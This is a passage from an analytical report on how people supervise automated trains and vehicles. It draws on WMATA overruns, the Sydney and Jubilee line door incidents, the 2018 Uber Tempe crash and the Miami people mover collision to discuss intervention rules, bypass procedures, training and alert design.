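| 20 mph | 0.87 m/s² | 1.09 m/s² |
| 25 mph | 1.37 m/s² | 1.81 m/s² |
| 30 mph | 1.97 m/s² | 2.78 m/s² |

The 42 mph entry limit supports this reading of the marker. When a train brakes evenly, its speed falls with the square root of the distance left. A train that enters a 600-foot platform at 42 mph and brakes this way to stop at the far end slows to half that speed, 21 mph, with a quarter of the platform, 150 feet, to go. The threshold is therefore very close to the speed of a fast but permitted approach.

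The directive also leaves a human operator little time to react. If the brakes slow the train at 1 m/s², an operator who passes the marker at exactly 20 mph has about 0.6 seconds to start braking. At 25 mph, an operator who reacts in one second needs a deceleration of 1.8 m/s² to stop in time, which is more than a metro train's normal brakes usually provide. On these figures, following the directive would more often have shortened an overrun than prevented it.

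WMATA could have put the check further back. At 300 feet, the equivalent threshold is 28 mph, and a one-second delay raises the braking needed by only 16 percent. But an earlier check also catches more trains that would have slowed down properly anyway.

False alarms matter here because good stops far outnumber bad ones. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) reports that Red Line trains made 674,249 automatic stops up to 5 April 2025, and its monthly figures add up to 212 overruns in ATO. If operators had misjudged one good stop in a thousand and pressed ATO Stop, they would have intervened needlessly about 670 times. If a third of those interventions had ended in an overrun, operators would have caused more overruns than the line actually had. A rule that makes people wait is reasonable when the automation is right 99.97 percent of the time and a mistake usually means a missed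 platform, but it would be a terrible rule when there is a person on the track.

### What happened to the overruns

Overruns on the Red Line fell steadily over the next three months. The daily rates below are WMATA's counts divided by the number of days in each period.

| Period | Overruns in ATO | Per day | What WMATA changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Dec to 15 Jan | 84 | 2.6 | Issued the directive on 31 December |
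| 16 Jan to 15 Feb | 69 | 2.2 | Clarified the use of ATO Stop on 7 February |
| 16 Feb to 15 Mar | 46 | 1.6 | |
| 16 Mar to 5 Apr | 13 | 0.6 | Began deactivating the cancel button on 22 March |

The rule may have helped reduce overruns, and the deactivated button may have helped more, but operators were also gaining experience, and a WMATA working group had been looking for causes since early January. Judiciary Square station had 20 of the 69 overruns in the second period. WMATA traced the station's problem to 7000-series trains falsely detecting the coils that mark position along the track, a fault that instructions about buttons could not have fixed.

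In April 2025 the commission refused to let ATO spread to other lines because it could not agree that WMATA had adequately identified and mitigated the overrun hazard (WMSC, 2025). It approved the Green and Yellow lines in May and the rest in June, and WMATA has run ATO across the whole network since 15 June 2025. The commission attached six conditions to its approval of the last three lines, which are listed in WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025). One required WMATA to disable the cancel button on 7000-series trains by engineering means, which is a better remedy than telling several hundred people never to press it.

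That inspection took place on a November night when engineers tested new software on two trains. At one station the train stopped early with error code 97, which meant its estimate of the remaining distance didn't fit the station. The operator pressed "Restart ATO" and the train moved to the marker at about 5 mph. On the return trip, it stopped short at the same station.

By March 2026 the known contributing factors included the railcars' braking characteristics, software, track conditions and operations, according to WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) for that month. WMATA was finding that no single instruction or software update would be enough. The 7000-series fleet had run little in ATO before the launch, so both organisations were learning how it behaved from trains in passenger service. In April the commission heard that overruns had averaged 216 a month since June 2025, 199 of them in ATO and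 the overwhelming majority on 7000-series trains, according to its *Minutes* (2026) for that meeting. By June the count had dropped from April's, but overruns were still the most common event reported to the commission. WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) for June record that the new software was helping but did not appear to be a complete solution.

The commission's counts are hard to reconcile. It reported 538 overruns from January to late October 2025, yet 216 a month from mid-June would alone make about 970 by late October. For 2024, when operators drove mostly by hand, it gave 111 overruns up to 29 October in one document and 155 up to 1 October in another, WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024). Different definitions may explain the discrepancies. All of the counts show a large increase under ATO, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

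WMATA may well be right to accept many station overruns in ATO, because ATO prevents red signal overruns, which are more dangerous and can put a train in the path of another. WMATA knows of no comparable agency that treats station overruns as safety events. Two unnamed peers stop correctly about as often, 99.98 percent of the time, though both have platforms longer than their trains. WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reports 7.5 station overruns a day but no red signal overruns in ATO since June 2025. WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection* (2026) reports six red signal overruns on the network in the first 14 weeks of 2026, presumably by trains being driven manually.

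The buttons were probably a small part of the problem. WMATA's first explanation focused on what operators were doing wrong, but its later ones were mostly about trains and software. The directive was still worth issuing because it was quick and cheap, while the engineering work took more than a year. Associated Press' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) reported in October that Washington officials had advanced a plan that could let computers fully control one line, so the question may eventually no longer apply there.

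### Authority shared with the control centre

The simplest way to share authority is to let the onboard supervisor stop at any time but require the control centre's permission to move again. A needless stop usually causes a delay, whereas moving without permission can cause a train to run into the back of another. The control centre can see the other train on its screens, but the supervisor may not see it until it is too late.

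WMSC's *Improper Vehicle Movement At or Near Shady Grove Station and Union Station* (2026) describes two incidents on the Red Line in March 2025 in which this arrangement failed.

Near Union Station, a controller wanted a train to slow down to keep to the schedule but couldn't reach the operator by radio. The controller removed the train's speed commands, the signals that set its maximum speed. The operator should then have called in. Instead, they switched from ATO to manual, entered a code that releases the brakes, and drove about 200 metres without permission. The operator later said they knew the rule and admitted they had not looked for a train ahead.

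The Shady Grove operator's mistake was more understandable. Just before five in the morning, a yard controller cleared the train as far as a signal and told the operator to "contact", without saying whom. The operator called the terminal supervisor, who had not yet come on duty, and called again 41 seconds later. One second after the second call, the train passed the signal without speed commands, heading for a platform where another train was standing. The trains did not collide, and the operator's train pulled into the platform after the other had left.

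The operator broke a clear rule against moving without speed commands, but the commission also found that WMATA had no comprehensive procedure for operators to follow when nobody is in the terminal. A rule that requires permission should name the person who gives it, name a second person to call if the first doesn't answer, and tell the operator to stay put if no one answers, all of which fits on a card in the cab.

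The rule also depends on operators being able to reach a controller by radio. The commission found in 2025 that Metrorail had neither a reliable radio system nor enough controllers. Under those conditions, operators following the rule have to sit in a stationary train and call controllers who may not hear them, and some will eventually move the train without an answer.

Engineers could make the brake-release code work only after the control centre unlocks it. This would prevent operators from using it on impulse, but a failed data link would strand the train, perhaps in a smoky tunnel. On its newer trains, WMATA instead requires operators to get permission before they enter the code. Inspectors checked seven uses of this procedure in 2026, according to WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026). Such checks matter because controllers catch mistakes only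 if they are watching for them. In March 2024, when ATO was still forbidden, one operator ran an empty train in ATO through seven stations. In a related case, controllers had a display that detects trains in the wrong mode but failed to monitor it.

### Bypassing a door interlock in Sydney and London

Bypassing a safeguard means deliberately disabling it so that service can continue. Railways need to be able to do this. A door interlock, for example, stops a train from moving unless every door registers as closed, so one broken sensor on a closed door can strand hundreds of people between stations. Once someone bypasses the interlock, the train can move with its doors open, so a person has to check that they are shut.

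In Sydney, on the morning of 2 April 2025, a packed driverless metro train left Chatswood station with a door open. O'Sullivan's Sydney Morning Herald report, *Metro passengers left hanging on as door stays open on driverless train* (2025), gives the operator's account. The control centre identified the door fault at 8.01 and tried to fix it remotely. When that failed, it told two staff aboard to close the door by hand. The train then ran to the next station, Crows Nest, while the two staff stood beside the opening and kept passengers back. A sign above the door read "This door is out of service." Trains on the line can reach 100 km/h, according to IBTimes AU's *Sydney Metro Train Door Malfunction Leaves Passengers Stunned, Sparking Safety Concerns* (2025).

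Officials gave slightly different descriptions of the error. The transport minister told reporters he had been advised that a manual override was not the correct procedure. Sydney Metro's chief executive said the override procedure "was not fully followed" and that the door was not fully secured, according to City Hub's *Sydney Metro Testing Begins in South-West as Door Incident Triggers Safety Review*. These statements are compatible if the staff took the door out of the interlock but failed to shut it. The chief executive also said that the control centre applied the emergency brakes, which is harder to reconcile with the company's account that the train simply completed its trip.

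On 1 September 2018, a Jubilee line train left Finchley Road station in London with ten doorways open and ran to the next station. Nobody was hurt. The operator in the cab was dealing with a door fault. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the operator had overridden the interlock and set off without realising that the doors were still open.

| | Sydney, 2025 | Finchley Road, 2018 |
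|---|---|---|
| Who overrode the interlock | Staff aboard, after the control centre told them to close the door by hand | The train operator |
| Who could see the opening | The two staff and the passengers near them | Passengers; the operator was in the cab, ahead of the doors |
| Who could stop the train | The control centre; whether the staff could is unclear | The operator |

In London one person had all the authority but lacked the information, whereas in Sydney the staff at the door had the information but were not driving and may have had no stop control. Whoever let the Sydney train leave was apparently relying on a door status that the override had made meaningless. If the control centre had refused to release the train until someone at the door reported "shut and locked, I have pushed against it", the train would probably have stayed at Chatswood.

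The two staff reacted sensibly once the train was moving, and the minister praised them. But standing next to an open doorway protects people much less well than a door does. The rail union's secretary said, reasonably, that the staff "were put at incredible risk". Even an emergency stop would have been risky for them, because they could have stumbled and fallen through the opening.

The union also suggested that pressure to run on time led to the override. The minister replied that there was no evidence of this, according to Railway Supply's *Sydney Metro Safety Faces Scrutiny After Open Door Incident*. Nobody has published any, but it is easy to see why an override would be tempting. Trains run every four minutes at peak times. If the run to Crows Nest takes two minutes at an average of 60 km/h, it would take twelve at 10 km/h, long enough to delay the next three trains. Emptying a packed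 train at Chatswood would also have taken time.

The national rail safety regulator was investigating by 11 April 2025, according to *Safety Failures on Sydney Metro* (2025), a bulletin from the firefighters' union FBEU. No finding appears to be public, so the explanation still relies on what the company and the government said in the first few days. Both had an interest in blaming a staff lapse rather than the procedure. The company said it had reinforced its protocols, and the minister expected the regulator to require no changes.

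### What a bypass procedure should contain

A bypass rule needs the same four parts as an intervention rule, and must also state what replaces the safeguard and when the bypass ends. For a door, the replacement is a person who looks at the door and pushes it. Walking the length of a Jubilee line train, roughly 125 metres, takes about a minute and a half. That is a long delay on a busy line, but station staff can do some of the walking, and an operator who has just seen a door fault has good reason to wait.

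Someone other than the operator who wants to leave should check the doors. An operator who is under pressure and has already decided that the fault is a bad sensor will tend to see the doors as closed even if they are open. Having a second person confirm by radio helps if that person has seen the doors and isn't just repeating what the operator said.

Designers can limit the damage from a missed check by restricting the train to walking pace while the interlock is off and restoring the interlock automatically at the next stop. They can also have the bypass trigger an alarm in the control centre. In Washington, the system logs an alarm when an operator cuts out automatic train protection, and the commission's inspectors compare those logs with recordings of train movements and radio calls to see whether people followed the rules.

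The strongest argument against a strict bypass procedure is that staff who have to make three calls to move a train with a broken sensor may find a quicker method and teach it to each other. The official procedure therefore has to be fast enough to use at rush hour. The company should also review how often staff need it, because a door that has to be bypassed every week needs repair.

### Selecting, training and drilling supervisors

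Rules like these help only if people remember them under pressure. At Finchley Road, the investigators thought that the sudden change from the low workload of automatic running to a demanding fault had probably affected the operator. Bainbridge described a similar problem with automation.

Three guidance documents cover training for onboard supervisors of road vehicles. SAE J3018, revised in 2020, covers the training of test drivers aboard Level 3 to 5 prototypes and the conduct of the road tests. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance is for the same kind of driver but gives more attention to selecting drivers and supervising them on the job. PAS 1884, published by the British standards body BSI in 2021, is for "safety operators" in trials, including those who work remotely. It is probably the closest fit for a shuttle company, because the other two assume a driver in a conventional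 seat.

The documents agree on most of the basics. Companies should screen candidates, teach them what the automation can and can't do, let them practise takeovers away from traffic, and keep checking their alertness and skill afterwards. None of the documents can set a threshold such as 20 mph at 150 feet, because that depends on the vehicle and the route. They were also written for testing, where watching the vehicle is most of the job, whereas an attendant on a public shuttle has to watch it while helping someone with a wheelchair.

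Rail certification can be more exacting. After the commission found in 2024 that WMATA had certified people to operate trains who should not have passed, WMATA rebuilt the process, and each task now has a definition, a standard and an allowable time. A time limit is a good idea for any intervention, because an attendant who can explain the emergency stop perfectly may still take six seconds to press it, which is too slow.

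Signing a directive is much weaker evidence of competence. When a commission inspector visited a Washington training class unannounced in February 2025, the slides were up to date, and the instructors and students said they had read, understood and signed the new rule about the buttons. This shows that WMATA had taught the rule. To test whether operators could apply it, an instructor would have to run simulator approaches that pass the marker at 17, 19, 22 and 25 mph, in random order, and record who pressed the button and how quickly.

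Operators need drills because each of them rarely encounters a real case. WMATA reported 1.15 million station stops a month in 2025. With 199 overruns a month in ATO, that is about one in 5,800 stops. An operator who makes 150 stops a shift would meet one roughly every 39 shifts, or about every two months. A simulator can produce ten in an hour, but it should mix them with many normal stops, or operators will learn to expect trouble and press too soon.

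Shuttle operators in Detroit learned to anticipate faults, such as braking for steam from manholes, but each had to learn this on the road. A company can instead list the places on the route where faults occur, with the cue to look for and the action to take at each. New attendants can then ride with an experienced one until they can predict what the shuttle will do at each place. A simple test is to ask them to say their predictions aloud, since a trainee who is surprised by the shuttle is not ready to supervise it alone.

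This knowledge goes out of date whenever the software changes. An update may stop the vehicle from braking at one manhole but make it hesitate at a junction that never gave trouble before. Experienced attendants may be the slowest to notice because they no longer expect trouble there. After each update, the company should run the route without passengers, correct the list and tell attendants what has changed before they go back into service.

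## How automation can help the supervisor notice and act

The supervisor has to notice a new kind of fault as it develops, because a list of known trouble spots won't include it. The vehicle's sensors often pick up signs of trouble before a person does, but this helps only if the vehicle warns the supervisor in time. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, according to the NTSB. The car first warned the person in the driver's seat 0.2 seconds before impact.

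### Four kinds of support

A display shows what the automation has detected and what it will do next. An alert signals that the supervisor needs to act. Attention monitoring uses a camera or other sensor to check that the supervisor is watching, and warns them if they aren't. Independent protection, such as ATP on a train or automatic emergency braking in a car, acts by itself if the supervisor doesn't.

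| Support | Example | What it assumes about the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Display | A screen that outlines each pedestrian the vehicle has detected | Looks at it and has time to interpret it |
| Alert | A voice that says "Brake" | Hears it, believes it and can act before time runs out |
| Attention monitoring | A chime after three seconds of looking away | Will recognise danger once their eyes are on the road |
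| Independent protection | Automatic emergency braking | Has not disabled it |

A display is most useful when it differs from what the supervisor can see. If a child is standing at the kerb and the screen shows an empty pavement, the attendant can stop the shuttle without waiting to see how it behaves. But at 25 km/h the shuttle covers 7 metres during a one-second glance at the screen. The display should therefore be close to the line of sight and show only a few things, such as the vehicle's next move and the objects it is reacting to.

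An alert works wherever the supervisor is looking, but it must come early enough. By the stopping-distance formula, a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² has to start braking 1.2 seconds before it would reach an obstacle. If the attendant takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the alert must come at least 3.9 seconds ahead.

### Why watching is difficult

Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch for long when almost nothing happens rests on wartime research. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed more submarines later in their watches. In a two-hour test, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and press a key at the rare double steps. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second, and did not improve after that. Psychologists call this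 decline the vigilance decrement.

A supervisor's attention may decline less when watching a street than when watching a blank dial, because a street gives them more to look at. Still, *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of takeover by drivers, cites evidence that long passive monitoring slows takeovers and increases the risk of a crash when the automation fails.

Automation complacency is a different problem, in which people who have seen a system work well stop checking it closely, especially when they have other tasks. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths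 when it kept changing. They also did well when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

Breaks and short shifts help with the vigilance decrement but do less for complacency, because an attendant returns from a break just as confident in the shuttle. Taking away side tasks should help more with complacency, but looking after passengers is part of the job on a public shuttle.

### How quickly people take over

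Most takeover experiments put ordinary drivers in a simulator. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) has a typical design. Drivers took over in nine scenarios, which combined three traffic densities with three side tasks, and the researchers measured both how fast they reacted and how well they took over. Reaction time alone can mislead, because a driver who grabs the wheel within a second may still swerve into the next lane.

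*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. In that time, a shuttle at 25 km/h covers 19 metres and a car at 45 mph covers 54. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took over more quickly when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or a vibration, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device.

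Takeover times vary even more when people have no deadline. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control on a motorway when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A company that plans around the average would allow too little time for its slower staff.

These drivers could read or play a game until the car alerted them, whereas an onboard supervisor is supposed to be watching already. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) is probably the closest experiment to a supervisor's job. Victor and colleagues put drivers on a test track in a car that steered and braked very reliably. The drivers had to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After half an hour, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large rubbish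 bag, and the automation did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

That result is a serious problem for attention monitoring, because a camera would have rated all 21 drivers as attentive. Training about the system's limits might help, although the drivers who were explicitly told about them crashed too. Stopping for a real obstacle during training might teach drivers those limits better than a briefing does.

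Professional safety drivers seem to respond faster. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports that companies testing in California had filed with the state. Drivers took over in 0.83 seconds on average after the automation disengaged, though they took longer as the cars accumulated more miles. The companies supplied the times themselves and may have measured them differently. Disengagements are also easier to respond to because the car alerts the driver, which it would not do if the automation stayed engaged while driving towards a pedestrian.

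Onboard supervisors may react faster or slower than the ordinary drivers tested in simulators. Their training and their instruction to watch ought to make them faster. But volunteers in a simulator know that something will happen within the hour, while a supervisor may go months without an emergency. A shuttle attendant may also be standing with their back to the road, which no driving simulator includes. The best estimate of reaction time comes from testing a company's own staff, unannounced, late in an ordinary shift.

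### The Tempe crash

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental automated driving system. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it was travelling at about 44 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road where there was no crosswalk. The operator was alone in the car. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data and inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
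|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer round an object partly in its lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
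| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts steering left |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |

The car had plenty of data about the pedestrian, but whenever its software changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions and so could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. The software also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

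Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the pause began, even though the design relied on her most at that moment. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash once the pause ended, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

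NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. That looks nearly a second too low. Police tests suggested that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. At the recorded speeds, the car was still that far away 1.1 seconds before impact. NTSB put the deadline for braking at about 2 seconds before impact, apparently because it subtracted the whole time the car needed to stop, without accounting for the car covering less ground while braking than it would at full speed.

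Even so, an alert issued when the software predicted the collision would have come too late, leaving the operator a tenth of a second to respond. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. At that pace, she would have needed a warning 4.1 seconds before impact, when the software classified the pedestrian as a stationary vehicle outside the car's path. Only an alert triggered by uncertainty, such as when an object's classification had already changed twice, could have come that early.

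### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set which system's braking commands took priority. Nine months later, Uber was testing with both systems active.

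Volvo simulated the crash with its equipment switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the automatic braking 1.4 seconds before. Without a response from the driver, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

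Uber's software could also have reduced the harm, but only slightly under its original settings. It limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber let deceleration increase four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 mph, a speed a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

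Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. Before then, one operator watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber put a tablet on the dashboard that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators that this let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the operator's workload and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

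The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A colleague in the next seat would probably have made that harder, but two people are not independent safeguards, because the same conversation can distract them both.

### The camera that nobody was watching

The operator looked towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds.

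The inward-facing camera recorded all this but did not sound a warning, and supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and Uber dismissed half of them. As far as NTSB could find, nobody had checked this operator's recordings, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

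Uber later installed a camera that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The chime's delay would determine how much it could have helped during the final glance, because the operator looked down 6 seconds before impact and the last chance to brake came 1.1 seconds before impact.

| Chime sounds after | Time left to look up, understand and brake |
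|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.9 s |
| 3 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 s | 0.9 s |

An average driver might just have managed it with a two-second setting, but almost nobody would have with a four-second one. The camera would have been most useful earlier in the evening, when a supervisor could have seen the first long glances and called the car back.

NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. By streaming a show, she also deliberately broke a rule she had been taught. Complacency and deliberate rule-breaking are compatible explanations. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and people are more willing to break a rule when breaking it has never had consequences. A company can discipline one operator, but it should expect all the others to face the same temptation.

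### The Metrorail overrun in 2023

On 17 March 2023 a Washington Metrorail operator switched a Silver Line train to automatic train operation (ATO), which had been forbidden since 2009. The train failed to detect the markers that start its programmed stop at Innovation Center station and ran along the platform without slowing. The operator pressed the ATO stop button and then the emergency button, but the train stopped about 114 feet past its intended stopping point, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024).

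The incident became known for the operator's eating, but according to the detailed investigation, the operator ate on the earlier outbound trip, mostly while the train was in automatic mode. Cooper's *Metrorail operator was eating meal when train overshot Silver Line station* reported the safety commission's chief executive as saying that video related to the event showed the operator eating while operating the train. WMATA still listed eating as an example of the inattention that contributed to the overrun. The meal is good evidence of how the operator treated automatic running that morning, but it doesn't explain why they pressed the buttons late.

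The operator told investigators that the station-stop signal dropped out as the train entered the station and that they did not react quickly enough. If the train was travelling at 30 to 40 mph, pressing the button 2 to 2.6 seconds sooner would have stopped it in the right place. The investigators criticised the operator for not monitoring the console, but a console display works only if the operator is looking at it at the right moment. A tone for "no station stop detected" before the train reached the platform would have helped more, and it would not have sounded at normal stops.

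Independent automatic train protection (ATP) did not help because it enforces limits on speed and separation, and a train that runs past an empty platform may stay within both.

Tiredness may also have contributed. The operator said they used automatic mode to rest their hands, and had been paid for more than 200 hours in two weeks without a day off. Investigators found no signs of fatigue on the video. The operator reported sleeping 6.5 to 7 hours, but had only 8 hours off duty before the shift, which would have left little time to get home and back.

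### The Miami airport people mover

A driverless train at Miami International Airport ran with a staff member on duty aboard and a safeguard disabled. It was one of two trains on parallel tracks between the main building and a satellite terminal, a trip of about a minute. In the autumn of 2008, the south train kept losing power and stopping between stations. Technicians from the maintenance contractor, Johnson Controls, began taking one-hour turns riding it so that they could restart it quickly. They left the manual control panels at its ends unlocked to save time.

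NTSB's *Miami International Airport, Automated People Mover Train Collision with Passenger Terminal Wall* (2011) explains how the train normally stopped. An onboard module counted signals from a wire along the track to calculate the remaining distance, and slowed the train accordingly. An independent system measured the train's speed near the platform and applied the emergency brakes if the train was going too fast. That system depended on a relay, an electrically operated switch, that triggered an emergency stop whenever it lost power, so a fault would stop the train.

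On 21 November a technician connected two terminals with a jumper wire to keep the train in service. The wire fed power to the relay continuously, so the relay could no longer trigger a stop. Another technician worked out from the circuit diagrams what the wire did and told the shift leader, who said to leave it in place. The site manager later said he had ordered that nobody use the wire with passengers aboard, but none of the technicians said they knew of this order. The company had no written procedure on the subject.

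A week later, on 28 November, a crystal in the module that counted the signals failed. The train entered the main station at about 20 mph without slowing and hit the wall at the end of the track. The technician and five passengers were injured, one of the passengers seriously, and a person on the platform needed medical attention.

This train normally braked at 2 mph per second, so from 20 mph it needed 10 seconds and about 147 feet to stop. It should have started slowing at least that far from its stopping point. At a constant 20 mph, it covered that distance in 5 seconds. The technician's time to act was the part of those 5 seconds in which a stop control could still have halted the train in the right place.

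| Way of stopping from 20 mph | Distance needed | Time to act after normal braking should have begun |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brakes at their design rate | 98 ft | 1.7 s |
| Emergency stop button, scaled from a test | 69 ft | 2.7 s |
| Opening a door, scaled from a test | 168 ft | None |

Both test results come from the north train, which investigators stopped from full speed, assumed here to be its 22 mph limit. The south train might have done worse, because its electrical braking had failed and its friction brakes had been overheating. But the technician had a little extra room between the stopping point and the wall, and even if the train had not stopped in time, braking would have softened the impact.

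It is unclear which stop control the technician could have reached in time. The sister train had an emergency stop button, since investigators pressed it in their test, but NTSB's account of the collision does not place a button within his reach or mention an attempt to use one. It describes him opening the car door with the emergency handle after the impact and going to let the passengers out. The unlocked panel was in his car, but it was there for driving a stalled train into the station. Such a panel is little help to a supervisor who is at the other end of the car or does not know that he needs it.

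### Whether a watching person can replace a safeguard

Having a qualified technician aboard a train does not necessarily make up for the temporary loss of an automatic safeguard. In Miami, the technician was there to restart the train if it stopped, and nobody seems to have made him responsible for what the safeguard did. NTSB described him as essentially a passenger while the train ran normally.

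Suppose he had been told to watch for a missed stop, with his hand on the emergency button. He would have had to notice that something had not happened, which is harder than noticing an alarm or an obstacle. He would then have had 1.7 to 2.7 seconds to react, while the average driver in the takeover studies needed 2.7 seconds even with a clear request. With 45-second stops, the train arrived at a platform about 34 times an hour, so he would also have had to stay ready through many uneventful arrivals.

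A person is also a much less reliable backup than a relay. Suppose, generously, that the watcher catches half of all missed stops, and that the relay system fails to act on one in 10,000. When the normal stopping system fails, a collision is then 5,000 times as likely with the watcher as with the relay. The normal system may go a week without failing, which is probably why the arrangement seemed to work until 28 November.

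Uber made a similar exchange in Tempe when it turned off Volvo's automatic braking and relied on its operator instead. Her job was to watch, and she had a brake pedal within reach, but nothing ensured that she was looking.

A person can replace a safeguard if the vehicle goes slowly enough. At 5 mph the Miami train needed only about 6 feet for an emergency stop. A technician who took 3 seconds to react would have stopped it within 28 feet. The designers had evidently considered this, because the proper override for the speed protection limited the train to 3 mph. The jumper wire removed the protection without imposing that limit.

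Driving the train by hand would also have been better than watching it, because a driver who brakes at every platform doesn't have to notice when the automation fails to brake. Taking the train out of service would have been simplest. The maintenance contract required this for malfunctions that significantly reduced safety, and the north train could have carried passengers alone, as it did after the collision.

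Independent protection also has to act early enough. In March 2014, a train operator nodded off as the train approached the end of the line at Chicago's O'Hare station, according to AASM's *Train operator admits falling asleep prior to accident at O'Hare station*. An NTSB investigator told reporters, including NBC Chicago, that a track device triggered the emergency brakes. NTSB's *Chicago Transit Authority Train Collides with Bumping Post and Escalator* (2015) reports that the train still rode over the bumping post and up an escalator, injuring 33 passengers. The device has to be far enough from the end of the track to stop a train arriving at the highest possible speed.

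### False alarms and intrusion

Uber's suppression of braking shows how far a company may go to avoid false alarms, but false alarms are a real problem. Suppose a shuttle needs its attendant's help with a serious hazard once in 200 hours, and its alert system catches 95 percent of these hazards but also gives one false alarm an hour. Only about one alert in 210 is genuine, and attendants will soon stop reacting. If engineers reduce false alarms to one in 20 hours, about one alert in 12 is genuine, which is still low but perhaps enough to keep attendants responding.

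Automation can help by choosing its response according to how much harm a false alarm would do. A false outline on a display does almost no harm, so the vehicle can outline every object it can't classify reliably. A sound interrupts people, so it should wait until the object is close to the vehicle's path. Hard braking can injure passengers, so it needs even stronger evidence. In Tempe, the car could have outlined the pedestrian on a display more than 5 seconds before impact and sounded a tone when its classification of her kept changing. The operator was looking at her phone, so she would have missed the outline but noticed the tone.

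False alarms may also be less common than engineers fear. Uber reported that hard braking for imaginary hazards did not increase after it removed the suppression. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, where the software had more time to check what it had detected, so the result may not hold at 45 mph.

Attention monitoring raises a different objection because people dislike having a camera pointed at their face for a whole shift. Staff may suspect that the company will use the recordings to discipline them for yawning, and some will learn to pass the check by facing forward while thinking about something else. Uber described its new camera as a coaching tool, though it also sent reports to supervisors. A company can make the camera more acceptable by keeping only the few seconds around each warning, since the chime works without a recording, and by agreeing with staff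 beforehand who may see the footage.

A gaze alarm designed for car drivers would frustrate the attendant on a public shuttle, who has good reasons to turn around. It would sound every time they helped someone with a wheelchair, and they would probably soon cover the lens. The shuttle could instead stay at the stop until the attendant presses a button to confirm they are facing the road again, and slow down if they have to turn away between stops.

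## Reviewing incidents in which a support was missing

A review usually starts with a log of events. The log may show when an attendant pressed the emergency stop, but it does not record that the horn was out of reach or that a needed alert was never designed.

A supervisor's failure to act is much easier to find than a missing support, because a reviewer who compares the log with the job description sees at once where an intervention is missing and who should have made it. The wording of a finding can also make an absent support sound like something the person did. In Las Vegas the controller was in storage, but the NTSB listed "the attendant's not being in a position to take manual control" as a contributing cause. A quick reader could take this as criticism of where he was standing.

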